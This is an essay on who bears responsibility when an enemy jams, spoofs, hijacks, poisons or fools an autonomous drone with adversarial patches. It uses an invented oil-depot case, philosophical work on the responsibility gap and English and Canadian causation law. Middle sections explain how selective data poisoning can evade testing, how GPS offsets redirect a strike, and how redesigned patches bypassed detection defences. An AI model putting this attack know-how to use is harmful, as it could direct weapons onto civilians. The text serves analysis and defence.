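# Who answers for the harm when an enemy deceives or redirects an autonomous weapon

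## What the dispute is about

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human action. It relies on sensors and software to tell a fuel tank from a farm building. An enemy can block or fake the signals it steers by, disguise one object as another, or seize the controls. If the weapon then kills civilians whom its users never meant to hit, both the side that launched it and the side that interfered with it have contributed to the deaths. The dispute is over whether the enemy's interference relieves the launching side of responsibility, or whether that side was already at fault for using a weapon that an enemy could manipulate. It grows out of an argument, now about twenty years old, over who is responsible when an autonomous weapon goes wrong without enemy interference.

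### The weapons, and what their users decide

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, count a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can find, choose and use force against a target with no person involved. The US Department of Defense has a similar definition. According to a UN report cited by the philosopher Miller (2025), one such weapon, a Kargu-2 drone, tracked and attacked members of the Libyan National Army in 2020 with no human stepping in. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, says only that the drone may have done so.

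An adaptive weapon is an autonomous weapon whose behaviour depends on a learned model, which is software that engineers trained on examples instead of writing rule by rule. Its behaviour may change with new data after an army fields it. Miller grants that this makes a weapon less predictable, other things being equal, but adds that an army can limit the problem, for instance by preventing the weapon from learning during a mission.

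The deployer is the commander, armed force or state that decides to use a weapon in a given operation. The deployer of an autonomous weapon does not choose the individual target. As Bo and colleagues describe it, the weapon carries target profiles, which are generalised descriptions of the things it should attack, and it strikes when something in its surroundings matches one. When activating the weapon, the user may not know exactly what it will hit, or where, or when. The deployer still chooses the profile, the area, the warhead size, how close to civilians the weapon will operate, and whether to launch it at all. These choices rest on assumptions about conditions at the time of the strike, and the enemy has strong reason to make those assumptions false.

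### The responsibility gap

The argument about machines and blame started in civilian life. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control here means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives in light of them. The principle gives clear answers for ordinary machines. A maker hands control of a device to its users by telling them what it will do. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, that person answers for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker answers for it, because candles are not supposed to explode.

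A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to steer. The vehicle drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that put it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Neither had enough control to deserve the blame, and there is no one else to blame. This is a responsibility gap, in which a harm calls for someone to answer for it but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

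Matthias also argued that as the programmer's influence over a machine shrinks, the influence of its surroundings grows, so that the programmer "transfers part of his control over the product to the environment". In his examples, the surroundings are Martian terrain, the users of an office lift, and the carpets a robot dog walks on. A weapon's surroundings differ from these because they include people who are trying to make it fail and may have studied it for months.

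Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war and added a moral premise. A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because an army that kills with nobody answerable treats its enemies like vermin. Sparrow's test case is an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers are responsible only if they were negligent, and they were not negligent if they warned buyers that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if the machine acted on what it learned later. Commanders already answer for artillery shells that land off target, but Sparrow argues that the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less its orders determine what it does, and the less fair it is to punish the officer who gave them. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires something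 that can suffer. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons, since nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

Sparrow's case differs from enemy interference because he stipulates that the machine made no targeting error, whereas jamming and deception work by producing errors. He also concedes that for a weapon that is merely hard to predict, "the analogy with existing weapons may be close enough", in which case the commander answers for it as for a stray shell. A drone that mistakes a grain silo for a fuel tank is surely a weapon of that kind. Matthias's version could still leave a gap in responsibility there, since it requires only that the machine learns and that nobody can predict the result. Sparrow expects armies to give up human oversight partly because the enemy will attack the radio link between the weapon and its overseer, so a weapon that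 can do without the link will survive longer. However, such a weapon is still open to other kinds of interference.

### The reply, and what the enemy does to it

The basic reply is that a human being chose to use the weapon, and whoever makes that choice answers for the result. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, answer Sparrow with his own comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to bear the blame. They see no gap in responsibility there, because Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around Uganda, is responsible for the killings those children carried out, and so are his adult lieutenants. In the same way, someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, however close to competent the learner may be. Miller holds that politicians and commanders are morally responsible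 for a weapon's unjust harm if they used it when they knew, or should have known, that its effects were unpredictable, and that designers and manufacturers who knew share that responsibility.

Other writers look for ways to ensure that somebody answers. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under fire have always been opaque, and that a machine's record of its inputs and the options it rejected can serve as evidence against a commander. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whose view Bo reports in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues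 instead that human soldiers also kill civilians by honest mistake without committing a crime, so a gap should worry us only if machines make it larger. Bo rejects this view, replying that the word "mistake" too often hides failures in the whole targeting process, and that nobody should treat the existing gap as inevitable.

The basic reply seems right but incomplete. An officer who cannot control which object the weapon strikes still controls whether anyone has to run the risk, and it is fair to ask that officer why the risk was worth taking. But the reply holds the deployer responsible because no other human being has acted since the launch. When the enemy interferes, its engineers have acted since then, and they are adults with purposes of their own whom a court could punish. Sparrow holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what that agent does. He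 was writing about machines, but the principle fits a human enemy far better, and if it is true, the deployer is not responsible for the harm.

This claim is probably too strong. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a scientist who kills colleagues on someone's orders, and the person who gave the order is morally responsible too. So two people can answer for the same death. But those two were acting together, as are the people in Miller's account of joint responsibility, who each do their part believing that they will bring about a shared end. A deployer and an enemy saboteur share no end. If the deployer still answers for the deaths, it must be for another reason, such as what the deployer knew about the enemy or the choice of a weapon so easy to fool.

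### Cause, blame and payment

People who argue about such deaths often do not keep three questions separate: who caused the harm, who is to blame for it, and who must pay or be punished. Matthias, for example, treats moral responsibility and legal liability together and distinguishes them only where he has to.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes causing harm from being to blame for it. In its example, a scientist gets a fly in her eye, stumbles, and breaks a glass tube whose toxic contents kill her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few would blame her. If she belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would have caused the same deaths and would also be to blame. On this view, a person must have helped cause a harm to be blamed for it, but helping to cause it is not enough. Proving that the enemy helped cause a death therefore does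 little to settle whether the deployer, who also helped cause it, is to blame.

Blame depends on what people knew, intended or neglected, and on how much anyone could demand of them. Simpson and Müller draw a comparison with engineering. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a certain range of conditions, which they call its tolerance level. If a once-in-300-years flood brings the bridge down, nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to build for such a flood. Simpson and Müller think that some civilian deaths from autonomous weapons could be blameless in the same way, but they make an exception for anyone who created the abnormal conditions. On their scheme, an enemy who jams a weapon could be blameworthy while the deployer is not, provided that the weapon had no need to withstand jamming, which is a lot to assume about a weapon of war.

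Compensation and punishment follow their own rules. Simpson and Müller say that a drug company may be justified in selling a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate, and may still owe those patients compensation. Bo and colleagues explain that the general rules of responsibility between states do not require a state's agents to be at fault, though particular obligations may. Criminal law is more demanding. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that commanders who helped cause an attack may still escape legal responsibility because they lacked intent, knowledge or recklessness. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and courts have not had to decide. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

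### The oil depot

How much the enemy's act matters may depend on what kind of act it was, and an invented case makes the differences easier to see. State A is at war with State B. A's commander launches an adaptive weapon, a long-range drone, at an oil depot that supplies B's army. The drone finds its way by satellite signals and then uses a camera and a learned model to pick out fuel tanks. B interferes. The drone misses the depot and hits a grain store with round steel silos, killing the civilians at work there. A's commander wanted none of this. B might have done it in any of five ways:

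- B jams the drone's navigation. Jamming means drowning out or blocking a signal that a weapon relies on. The drone drifts off course, continues by camera alone, and its model classes the silos as fuel tanks.
- B uses an adversarial input, which is an object, marking or signal designed to make a learned model misclassify what it senses. B has fixed patterned panels to the silos, and because of the panels the model classes them as fuel tanks.
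- B spoofs the drone's position. Spoofing means feeding a weapon false signals that it accepts as true. By its own reckoning the drone has reached the depot, but it is over the grain store, and it strikes there.
- B takes the drone over. A takeover means seizing the controls of a weapon and directing it as its operator would. One of B's officers flies it into the grain store.
- B poisoned the drone's training data months before. Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns so that it later errs in a way the attacker wants. B slipped in pictures of silos with the label "fuel tank".

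In every variant, A's launch and B's interference are both causes of the deaths, because the civilians would have lived if either had not happened, but blame is less evenly spread. When B jams the drone, B may want only to save its depot, and the drone's model, rather than a person, picks out the grain store. That makes this variant the closest to Matthias's Mars vehicle. When B takes over the drone, the drone's autonomy plays no part. B's officer chooses the grain store and flies the drone there, much as if B had stolen one of A's rifles and fired it, so the case for clearing A is strongest here. With the panels and the false position, B arranges what the drone's sensors pick up and A's software acts on it, so neither side can attribute the strike wholly to the other.

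If B poisons the training data instead of hijacking the drone, B acts months before A's commander launches it, so the last free human choice before the deaths is A's. The commander knows nothing of the tampering, but somebody on A's side gathered the data, tested the model and approved it for use, and had months to find the fault. In a hijacking, A may have only minutes to respond once B's officer is flying the drone, and perhaps no way to act at all.

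## How an enemy can deceive or redirect a weapon

The five variants of the oil depot case differ in how much control B has over where the drone strikes. The table ranks them from least control to most, assuming each works as B intends.

| Interference | What the enemy decides | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Roughly where the weapon loses a signal | Where it drifts and what it then strikes |
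| Data poisoning | Which kind of object the model gets wrong | Where and when a weapon meets such an object |
| Adversarial input | Which particular object the model gets wrong | Whether the weapon comes close enough, at a suitable angle |
| Spoofing | How far off the weapon flies, and in which direction | What its camera picks out on arrival, if it has one |
| Takeover | The place and moment of the strike | Very little |

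The order is rough, since a false position that only sends a drone off course gives the enemy less control than a well-made panel on a silo. It depends mostly on whether the enemy can choose the error or only cause one. Any miss is enough if B only wants to save its depot, but B needs better information to make the drone hit the grain store.

### Jamming

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 km above the Earth, so their signals are very weak when they reach the ground (Cockfield, 2026, *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale*). A much closer transmitter can drown them out with modest power.

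A weapon that loses its satellite signal can fall back on inertial navigation. Its sensors measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer adds these up from the last known position, along with any errors in the measurements. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant amount b and nothing corrects it, the computed position is off by about ½bt² after t seconds. A hypothetical error of a thousandth of a metre per second squared would put the position off by 45 m after five minutes and 180 m after ten. An enemy who jams the signal chooses when this drift starts, but its direction and size depend on faults in the weapon's sensors, which the enemy probably doesn't know.

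When jamming causes a weapon to drift off course, a camera can correct some of the error by matching the ground below to stored pictures or by looking for the target itself. The weapon then relies more on its learned model, which may mistake a similar-looking place or object for the right one. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* raises this as one possible explanation for a strike on a Latvian oil terminal in May 2026. It also notes that jamming's effects are harder to control than spoofing's, because jamming only blocks signals.

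Sparrow expected enemies to jam the radio link between a weapon and its overseer. An autonomous weapon keeps operating when this happens, but nobody can call it off.

### Data poisoning

Engineers train a model by showing it labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Anyone who can alter the pictures or the labels can therefore alter what the model learns. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, describe this attack, called poisoning, as a way to degrade either a weapon's learning process or the resulting model.

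Ordinary testing should catch crude poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, but selective poisoning is harder to spot. Suppose A tests its model on 10,000 pictures, 20 of which show grain silos. If the poisoned model classifies every silo as a fuel tank and is otherwise unchanged, its score drops by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the test pictures came from the same corrupted collection and carry its false labels, the score may not drop at all.

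B has then arranged for A's weapons to treat silos as targets. But A decides where those weapons fly, so B can't tell which silo they will hit, or when, or whether they will find one at all. B could narrow the possible targets by poisoning the data so that the model errs only when a rare mark is in view, and then painting that mark on a building of its choice. This kind of poisoning gives B about as much control as an adversarial input does.

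An adaptive weapon, which keeps learning in the field, gives the enemy another way to corrupt its model. To poison the original training data, B has to reach A's suppliers, the people who label the pictures, or a public collection that A's engineers use. Once the weapon learns from what it meets in battle, B supplies some of the data just by being present. B can set out decoys or repaint vehicles until the model learns a false pattern, without touching A's computers. Because the model keeps changing, the version in use next month is also no longer the one that A tested and approved.

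Matthias's remark about control passing from the programmer to the environment fits this case well. Miller's precaution of stopping a weapon from learning during a mission blocks the quickest way to poison its model. However, if A retrains the model between missions on footage from its drones, the model still learns from whatever B staged for them. These conclusions follow from how such models learn. Amoroso and colleagues treat poisoning as a threat to weapons but report no case of a weapon striking the wrong thing because of it.

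### Adversarial inputs

Let f be the model, x an image, and f(x) the label the model gives it. An adversarial input is an altered image x + d, where the change d is no larger than a bound e and f(x + d) differs from f(x). Researchers often measure d by the largest change to any single pixel. A common bound is 8/255, which means no brightness value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People barely notice changes of that size.

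This definition covers any error. To cause a specific error, the attacker picks a false label t in advance and needs f(x + d) = t. This is harder, since a change that stops the model from recognising a silo may make it output "water tower" or no label at all. The panels in the oil depot case work only if the model outputs "fuel tank".

Amoroso and colleagues recount early demonstrations in which slight changes to pictures led image classifiers to label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, and a cheap projector made a stop sign register as a 30 mph speed limit. They point out that a human operator would never mistake a bus for an ostrich because of such small changes. An officer's common sense is therefore a poor guide to which objects a model will confuse, and this matters when assigning blame.

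Outdoors, an attacker can't adjust every pixel that reaches the camera, but can cover part of an object with any pattern. The practical limit is the size of the patch rather than the strength of the change. The pattern also has to work after it is printed, in sunlight, at a distance and from a moving viewpoint. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hiding attacks, which keep a detector from finding a real object, from appearing attacks, in which a patch passes for an object that isn't there. An army that wants to protect its trucks needs a hiding attack. B's panels, which have to make a silo pass for a fuel tank, are closer to an appearing attack.

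Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report on hiding attacks against cars seen from above. The attacker knew every detail of the detector, an older one called YOLOv3. Cameras filmed three cars from about 40 m up, the height of a ten-storey building, and from a drone at about 60 m. The printed patches, either on the roof or on the ground around the car, cut the detector's average confidence that it was looking at a car to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. (Woo and Lee's table of these outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the outdoor figures may be older than the paper.)

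Roof patches worked better than ground patches outdoors, although ground patches had cut the detector's confidence more in computer tests, by 85.5% against 72.6%. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, while small errors in placement spoil a pattern on the ground. In the computer tests, random patterns on the roof cut the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 20, and designed patterns cut it to about 6 or lower. So a good part of the effect came from covering the roof, which any tarpaulin might do. Lower confidence can make a weapon overlook a car, but it doesn't let an enemy choose a new target for the weapon.

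In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) set out to cause a specific error in drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person in its camera image and keeps the box at a constant size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, as though the person had walked away. Xie and colleagues printed umbrellas with patterns that make the tracking model draw its box around a small part of the umbrella, so the drone closes in on whoever is holding it.

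When the team knew the tracking model, its best patterns brought the drone within half a metre in every trial on the two models used to test them. However, the drone was not flying. An experimenter carried it forward by hand until the box returned to its original size. The team then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing their tracking models. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 m away came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never hit the umbrella. Of two lighter drones, which follow from about 2 m, one crashed in six of its ten flights and the other in eight. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones.

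An attack's success seems to depend mostly on knowing the model. In recorded video, patterns built to pull a drone in step by step scored 53.6% on the team's measure of success against the models they were made for, but 4.0% against other models. A cruder pattern that happened to resemble a standing person did better against other models, scoring 13.1%. An enemy might get hold of a model by recovering a drone that failed to explode. Amoroso and colleagues also describe attacks that query a trained system to extract information about its training data, which may help an enemy fool it.

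Appearance has been another obstacle. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), many earlier patterns stand out to the human eye or need colours that real pigments and textiles can't easily reproduce. The paper's method builds patterns from a fixed palette, closer to the camouflage that armies already use. Deployers are becoming less able to assume that reconnaissance photographs will reveal a strange panel on a silo, as they perhaps once could.

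An enemy who marks an object chooses the victim in a way that an enemy who jams signals does not. But the mark has no effect until a weapon with a model that the mark can deceive comes close enough for its sensors to detect the mark clearly, and the deployer still decides where the weapon goes.

### Spoofing

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the signals it picks up. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that civilian GPS signals have no authentication or encryption, so a receiver can lock on to a stronger counterfeit signal, and the attacker then controls the position the receiver reports.

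A false shift in the reported position sends the weapon off target in the opposite direction. If the true position is p and the enemy adds a shift s, the receiver reports p + s. The autopilot steers until the reported position equals the target T, which happens when the true position is T − s. Suppose the depot lies 100 km due east of the launch site and B shifts the reported position 10 km east. The drone then dives after 90 km, when its receiver reports 100. If the grain store is at that point, B has made the drone hit it without altering the drone's target coordinates, model or warhead.

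To choose the point of impact in this way, B has to know or guess the target, since the shift is measured from there. An enemy who doesn't know the target can still push the drone 10 km west of it, but can't tell where that will be. The false position brings A's drone to the grain store, but the drone strikes only if its model classes the silos seen by its camera as fuel tanks. A weapon that attacks by coordinates alone has no such check.

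An enemy can falsify a drone's height in the same way. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes a 2012 test in which a radio signal from half a mile away made a drone's GPS receiver report that the aircraft was rising straight up, and the drone dropped. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first known unequivocal proof that someone could commandeer a drone by spoofing. Iran had claimed a few months earlier to have brought down an American drone by spoofing, but the claim remained unproven.

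Spoofing gives less control if the attacker wants to stay hidden. *Drones in Distress* (2019) distinguishes a covert attacker, who must avoid triggering the receiver's checks and may have to limit the changes imposed, from an overt one, who can impose any position but risks detection. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* adds that most defences for single drones ignore shifts of up to 10 m because they look like ordinary GPS error. Shifts that small can still make drones in a swarm collide, because each drone steers by its neighbours. In a city, a 10 m shift may also be enough to move a strike to the house next door, but it is too small to move one from a depot to a village.

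Some GPS receivers resist false signals. *UAVs Path Deviation Attacks* (2021) notes that an attacker can't change the content of military GPS messages. But the simplest form of spoofing, according to the paper, is to intercept signals and rebroadcast them, which doesn't require changing their content. In tests reported in *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022), a commercial drone rejected false signals both indoors and outdoors, but its handheld controller accepted them.

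Some spoofing isn't meant to steer a weapon to a chosen place. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They're in Peru* (2026), a foundation's note on a New York Times article, describes Ukraine's Lima system, which jams and spoofs satellite navigation so that drones register positions in Peru. Such a false position can ruin an attack, but it is a poor way to direct a drone at a particular building and gives the defender about as little control as jamming. Lithuania accuses Russia of something much more deliberate, which Livingstone's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) sums up as steering Ukrainian drones onto allied soil.

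### Takeover

An enemy can take over a drone in flight by hijacking its control link, a method that *Drones in Distress* lists separately from GPS spoofing. Wesson and Humphreys (2013) called for secure control signals to stop wrongdoers from taking control of an aircraft and perhaps using it as a weapon of terror.

People sometimes describe spoofing as commandeering too, as the University of Texas at Austin does, but it differs from a takeover. Under spoofing, the autopilot still heads for the coordinates that A entered, but B has falsified one of its measurements. After a takeover, A's coordinates no longer determine where the weapon goes.

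An enemy can take over a weapon in flight only if the weapon accepts commands after launch. A weapon that accepts none has no link to hijack, so autonomy protects it from takeover but leaves it more exposed to deception. Its own side can't call it off either. An army that wants to be able to stop an attack has to keep a channel open and secure it. It could build the weapon to accept only an order to abort, so that an enemy who broke in could waste the weapon but couldn't aim it.

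### Average accuracy and an enemy who chooses

When a manufacturer reports that a model is 99% accurate, the figure is an average over test images. It estimates the chance that the model will label another image x from the same source correctly, or P(f(x) = y), where y is the right label. Robust accuracy is the chance that the model stays right under every permitted change to the image, or P(f(x + d) = y for every d no larger than e), where d is the change and e is the largest size permitted. It can't be higher than ordinary accuracy, because making no change is permitted, but it can be far lower, because the model fails on an image if even one permitted change produces a wrong answer.

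Ordinary accuracy is a sensible guide to accidents, but an enemy deliberately searches for a model's mistakes. Suppose a model errs on one image in a million. A's drones might never meet such an image by chance. But if B finds one and can reproduce it on a panel, any drone that carries the model may make the error whenever it passes in suitable conditions. A's figure of one in a million was correct, but it didn't measure how often drones would err near the panel.

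Engineers can harden a model by training it on adversarial inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones. On unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the best ordinary model is right 99.5% of the time and the most robust hardened model 93.6%. The hardened model's accuracy falls to 75.28% under a standard attack within the 8/255 bound. The 98 hardened models tested at that bound averaged 87.5% without an attack and 53.4% with one.

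These tests use everyday photographs, so their results are not a sound basis for estimating a weapon's failure rate. The bound also excludes anything as crude as a printed panel, so a good score is little evidence that a system would withstand one.

Bunzel's main finding is that hardened models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate under ordinary conditions, depending on the test, than unhardened models of the same or similar design. A hardened weapon could therefore make more mistakes of its own, even if an enemy could cause fewer. Where the enemy seldom interferes, hardening might even lead to more civilian deaths than it prevents.

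### How well the defences hold

In 2022 Amoroso and colleagues wrote that no fix was available for either manipulated inputs or poisoning, because both exploit weaknesses inherent in deep learning. Later tests on manipulated inputs are somewhat more encouraging.

Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, with 11 defences, 13 kinds of patch attack and 11 detectors. The detectors had to find people and were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. Without a defence, detectors scored an average of about 31 against patches designed to hide people. The best defence, NutNet, raised the average to about 77, and two others, PAD and NAPGuard, came within a point of that. NutNet takes 71 milliseconds per image, but PAD takes about 30 seconds, which is far too slow for a weapon closing in on a target.

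The results were worse when the attacker knew which defence was in use and designed the patch to get around it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such attacks "can substantially bypass existing defenses". PAD and DIFFender held up well, though DIFFender takes about 12 seconds per image. Zmask and Jedi also held up, but they were among the weakest defences to begin with. None of the 11 defences was at once fast, effective and hard to get around. An army should probably plan for an enemy who knows the defence, since a captured weapon contains both the defence and the model.

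Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 kinds of printed patch at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m. The patches were less effective at greater distances and in brighter light, and the defences performed worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on. PAD, which had performed strongly in computer tests, did worse than several other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. This error would be dangerous in a weapon that is supposed to hold its fire when civilians are near.

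Training a defence on a wider range of patches helps, but unevenly. After retraining on the new collection of patches, one defence's score rose from 4 to 71 against a type of patch it had not been trained on, while another's rose only from 18 to 22. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no patch can succeed, provided the patches stay within an assumed number and size, but in war the enemy chooses both. Certified defences also scored lower, at around 70 in a test where the best uncertified defences stayed above 80.

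The same thing happened with the drones that follow people. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrellas against PercepGuard, which raises an alarm when a tracked object moves in a way that doesn't fit its type. It caught 60.7% of the original attacks, but only 2.8% after the team redesigned the patterns to evade it. The new patterns worked nearly as well as the old ones or better. A second defence, VOGUES, raised the alarm for about half of the redesigned attacks, but did so even more often for a plain umbrella.

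Defences against spoofing can use the weapon's own motion, which the enemy's transmitter doesn't reach. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes work at East Texas A&M University that looks for signs of a false position in a drone's speed, direction and elapsed time, without using GPS data. The researchers used records of 96 real flights, 54 of them under controlled spoofing. This kind of check should be good at catching a sudden jump of 10 km but much worse at catching a shift within normal error. Detection also doesn't give the weapon its true position. Once the weapon discards the false position, it has to rely on inertial navigation and its camera, as it would if the enemy had jammed its GPS.

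## When another person's act breaks the link to the deployer

When one person creates a danger and another makes use of it, the law usually does not hold the first responsible for the result if the second acted freely, deliberately and with full knowledge. State A's commander has good reason to invoke this doctrine, because State B's engineers interfered with the drone on purpose. But its conditions are strict, and B's interference meets them much better in some variants of the oil depot case than in others.

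### Factual cause and legal cause

Something is usually a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. A's launch and B's interference both meet it in every variant of the oil depot case.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose B had both poisoned the drone's training data and fixed patterned panels to the silos, and either alone would have made the model class the silos as fuel tanks. Removing just one would not have saved the workers, so the but-for test counts neither as a cause. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, defends the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which handles such cases better. The panels, the launch and the drone's arrival over the store together form a set of conditions sufficient for the deaths. The panels are a necessary part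 of that set, so they count as a cause, and the poisoned data counts by the same reasoning.

Legal cause is narrower than factual cause. An act is a legal cause of a harm if the law attributes the harm to the person who acted. The factory that made the drone's propeller is a factual cause of the deaths, but no court would hold it responsible for them. The Supreme Court of Canada gave up the term "legal causation" in October 2026, in the negligence case *Hemmings v Padmore*. *The dustbin of history?* (Plaxton, 2026) reports that the judges agreed the term is confusing and that courts should speak of "remoteness" instead. Three of them added that only factual causation is strictly a causal question. Remoteness is a judgement about whether a wrong and an injury are connected closely enough to make the wrongdoer liable. On the Canadian view, "the enemy broke the chain" is therefore a claim about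 who ought to be liable, even though it sounds like a report of what happened to the drone.

### A free, deliberate and informed act

The best-known statement of the doctrine comes from Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, which the English Court of Appeal quoted in *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026). Under this doctrine, a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided that the second person means to exploit the situation the first created and the two are not acting together.

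The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy supplied heroin to a man who injected himself with it and died. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, held that a supplier in that position is "never" guilty of manslaughter if the person who takes the drug is "a fully informed and responsible adult". It reasoned that the criminal law generally treats informed adults of sound mind as making their own decisions. It recognised exceptions for the young, for people not fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake.

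*Field* concerned how much a person must know to count as informed. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old retired teacher, and persuaded him to change his will. Farquhar died after drinking whisky that Field had supplied and taking a sedative. The trial judge told the jury that Farquhar's decision to drink need not clear Field if Farquhar did not know that Field meant the drink to kill him. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction. It compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a friend has promised to help, when the friend secretly intends to let the swimmer drown.

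In 2026 a new panel of the Court of Appeal disagreed. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky, often did so, and was not relying on Field to rescue him. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result in December 2026. It held that *Kennedy* remains good law and that a supplier's secret wish for someone's death does not by itself make that person's decision to drink uninformed. To make an informed decision, a person therefore has to know what the act is and roughly how dangerous it is, but not what everyone else involved hopes for.

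Farquhar and the man in *Kennedy* chose to risk their own lives. The workers at the grain store made no such choice, so A's commander cannot rely on the respect that courts show for people's choices about themselves. A needs the part of Hart and Honoré's rule that covers third parties.

### The deployer's argument

A's commander could set out the defence like this:

1. Nobody answers for a harm that another person brings about by a free, deliberate and informed act.
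2. B's manipulation of the drone was such an act.
3. B's manipulation brought about the deaths at the grain store.
4. So A's commander does not answer for those deaths.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is much broader than the legal rule, which applies only "normally" and only to criminal responsibility. A might still owe compensation, for example. The rule also applies only to acts that come after the defendant's own. If B poisoned the training data months before the launch, B's act did not come between the launch and the deaths, so the commander has to plead ignorance instead.

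### Does a free act clear everyone who came before it?

The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whose work the House of Lords relied on in *Kennedy*, wrote that the later actor replaces the earlier one "as the responsible actor" and that people think of the later act as breaking a "moral connection". Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another’s free intentional action*, denies that morality has any such rule.

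The argument rests on two invented cases. In the first, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him, knowing that the shot has an 80% chance of killing him. In the second, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of Omar, a violent man who believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone. Omar could resist his desire for revenge but freely chooses to kill Mouzone. As far as Blomberg knows, every legal system would let Stringer off in the second case.

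Blomberg points out that people directly control only their decisions and the movements of their bodies. Stringer moves a finger when he shoots and his lips when he talks. In both cases he intends the death, foresees it with equal confidence, and brings it about as planned. If he is fully to blame for the killing in the first case, he is fully to blame in the second. Omar is fully to blame as well, but that doesn't reduce Stringer's blame, because two people can each be fully to blame for one death.

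Some philosophers reply that a free person is too unreliable a link to carry responsibility. Unlike a bullet, Omar might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and walk away. Blomberg answers that responsibility depends on foresight, and that reliable links matter mainly because they make results easier to foresee. Someone who deliberately kills with a contraption so delicate that a draught could have upset it is still a murderer. A milder view is that Stringer answers for the outcome that Omar killed Mouzone but not for the killing itself. Blomberg cites Himmelreich's work on killer robots as a defence of a view of this kind, but argues that the distinction makes no moral difference. Even on the milder view, a deployer would still answer for the outcome.

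This is a strong argument against premise 1 as a general moral truth, but it does less to show that A's commander is to blame. Stringer wanted Mouzone dead, while the commander wanted no harm to come to anyone at the grain store. Blomberg finds it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's free wrongdoing is also to blame for it, though less than fully. The paper concentrates, however, on people who intend the result. So the commander can't rely on B's freedom alone to avoid blame, and has to say what A knew, or should have known, about the danger of interference.

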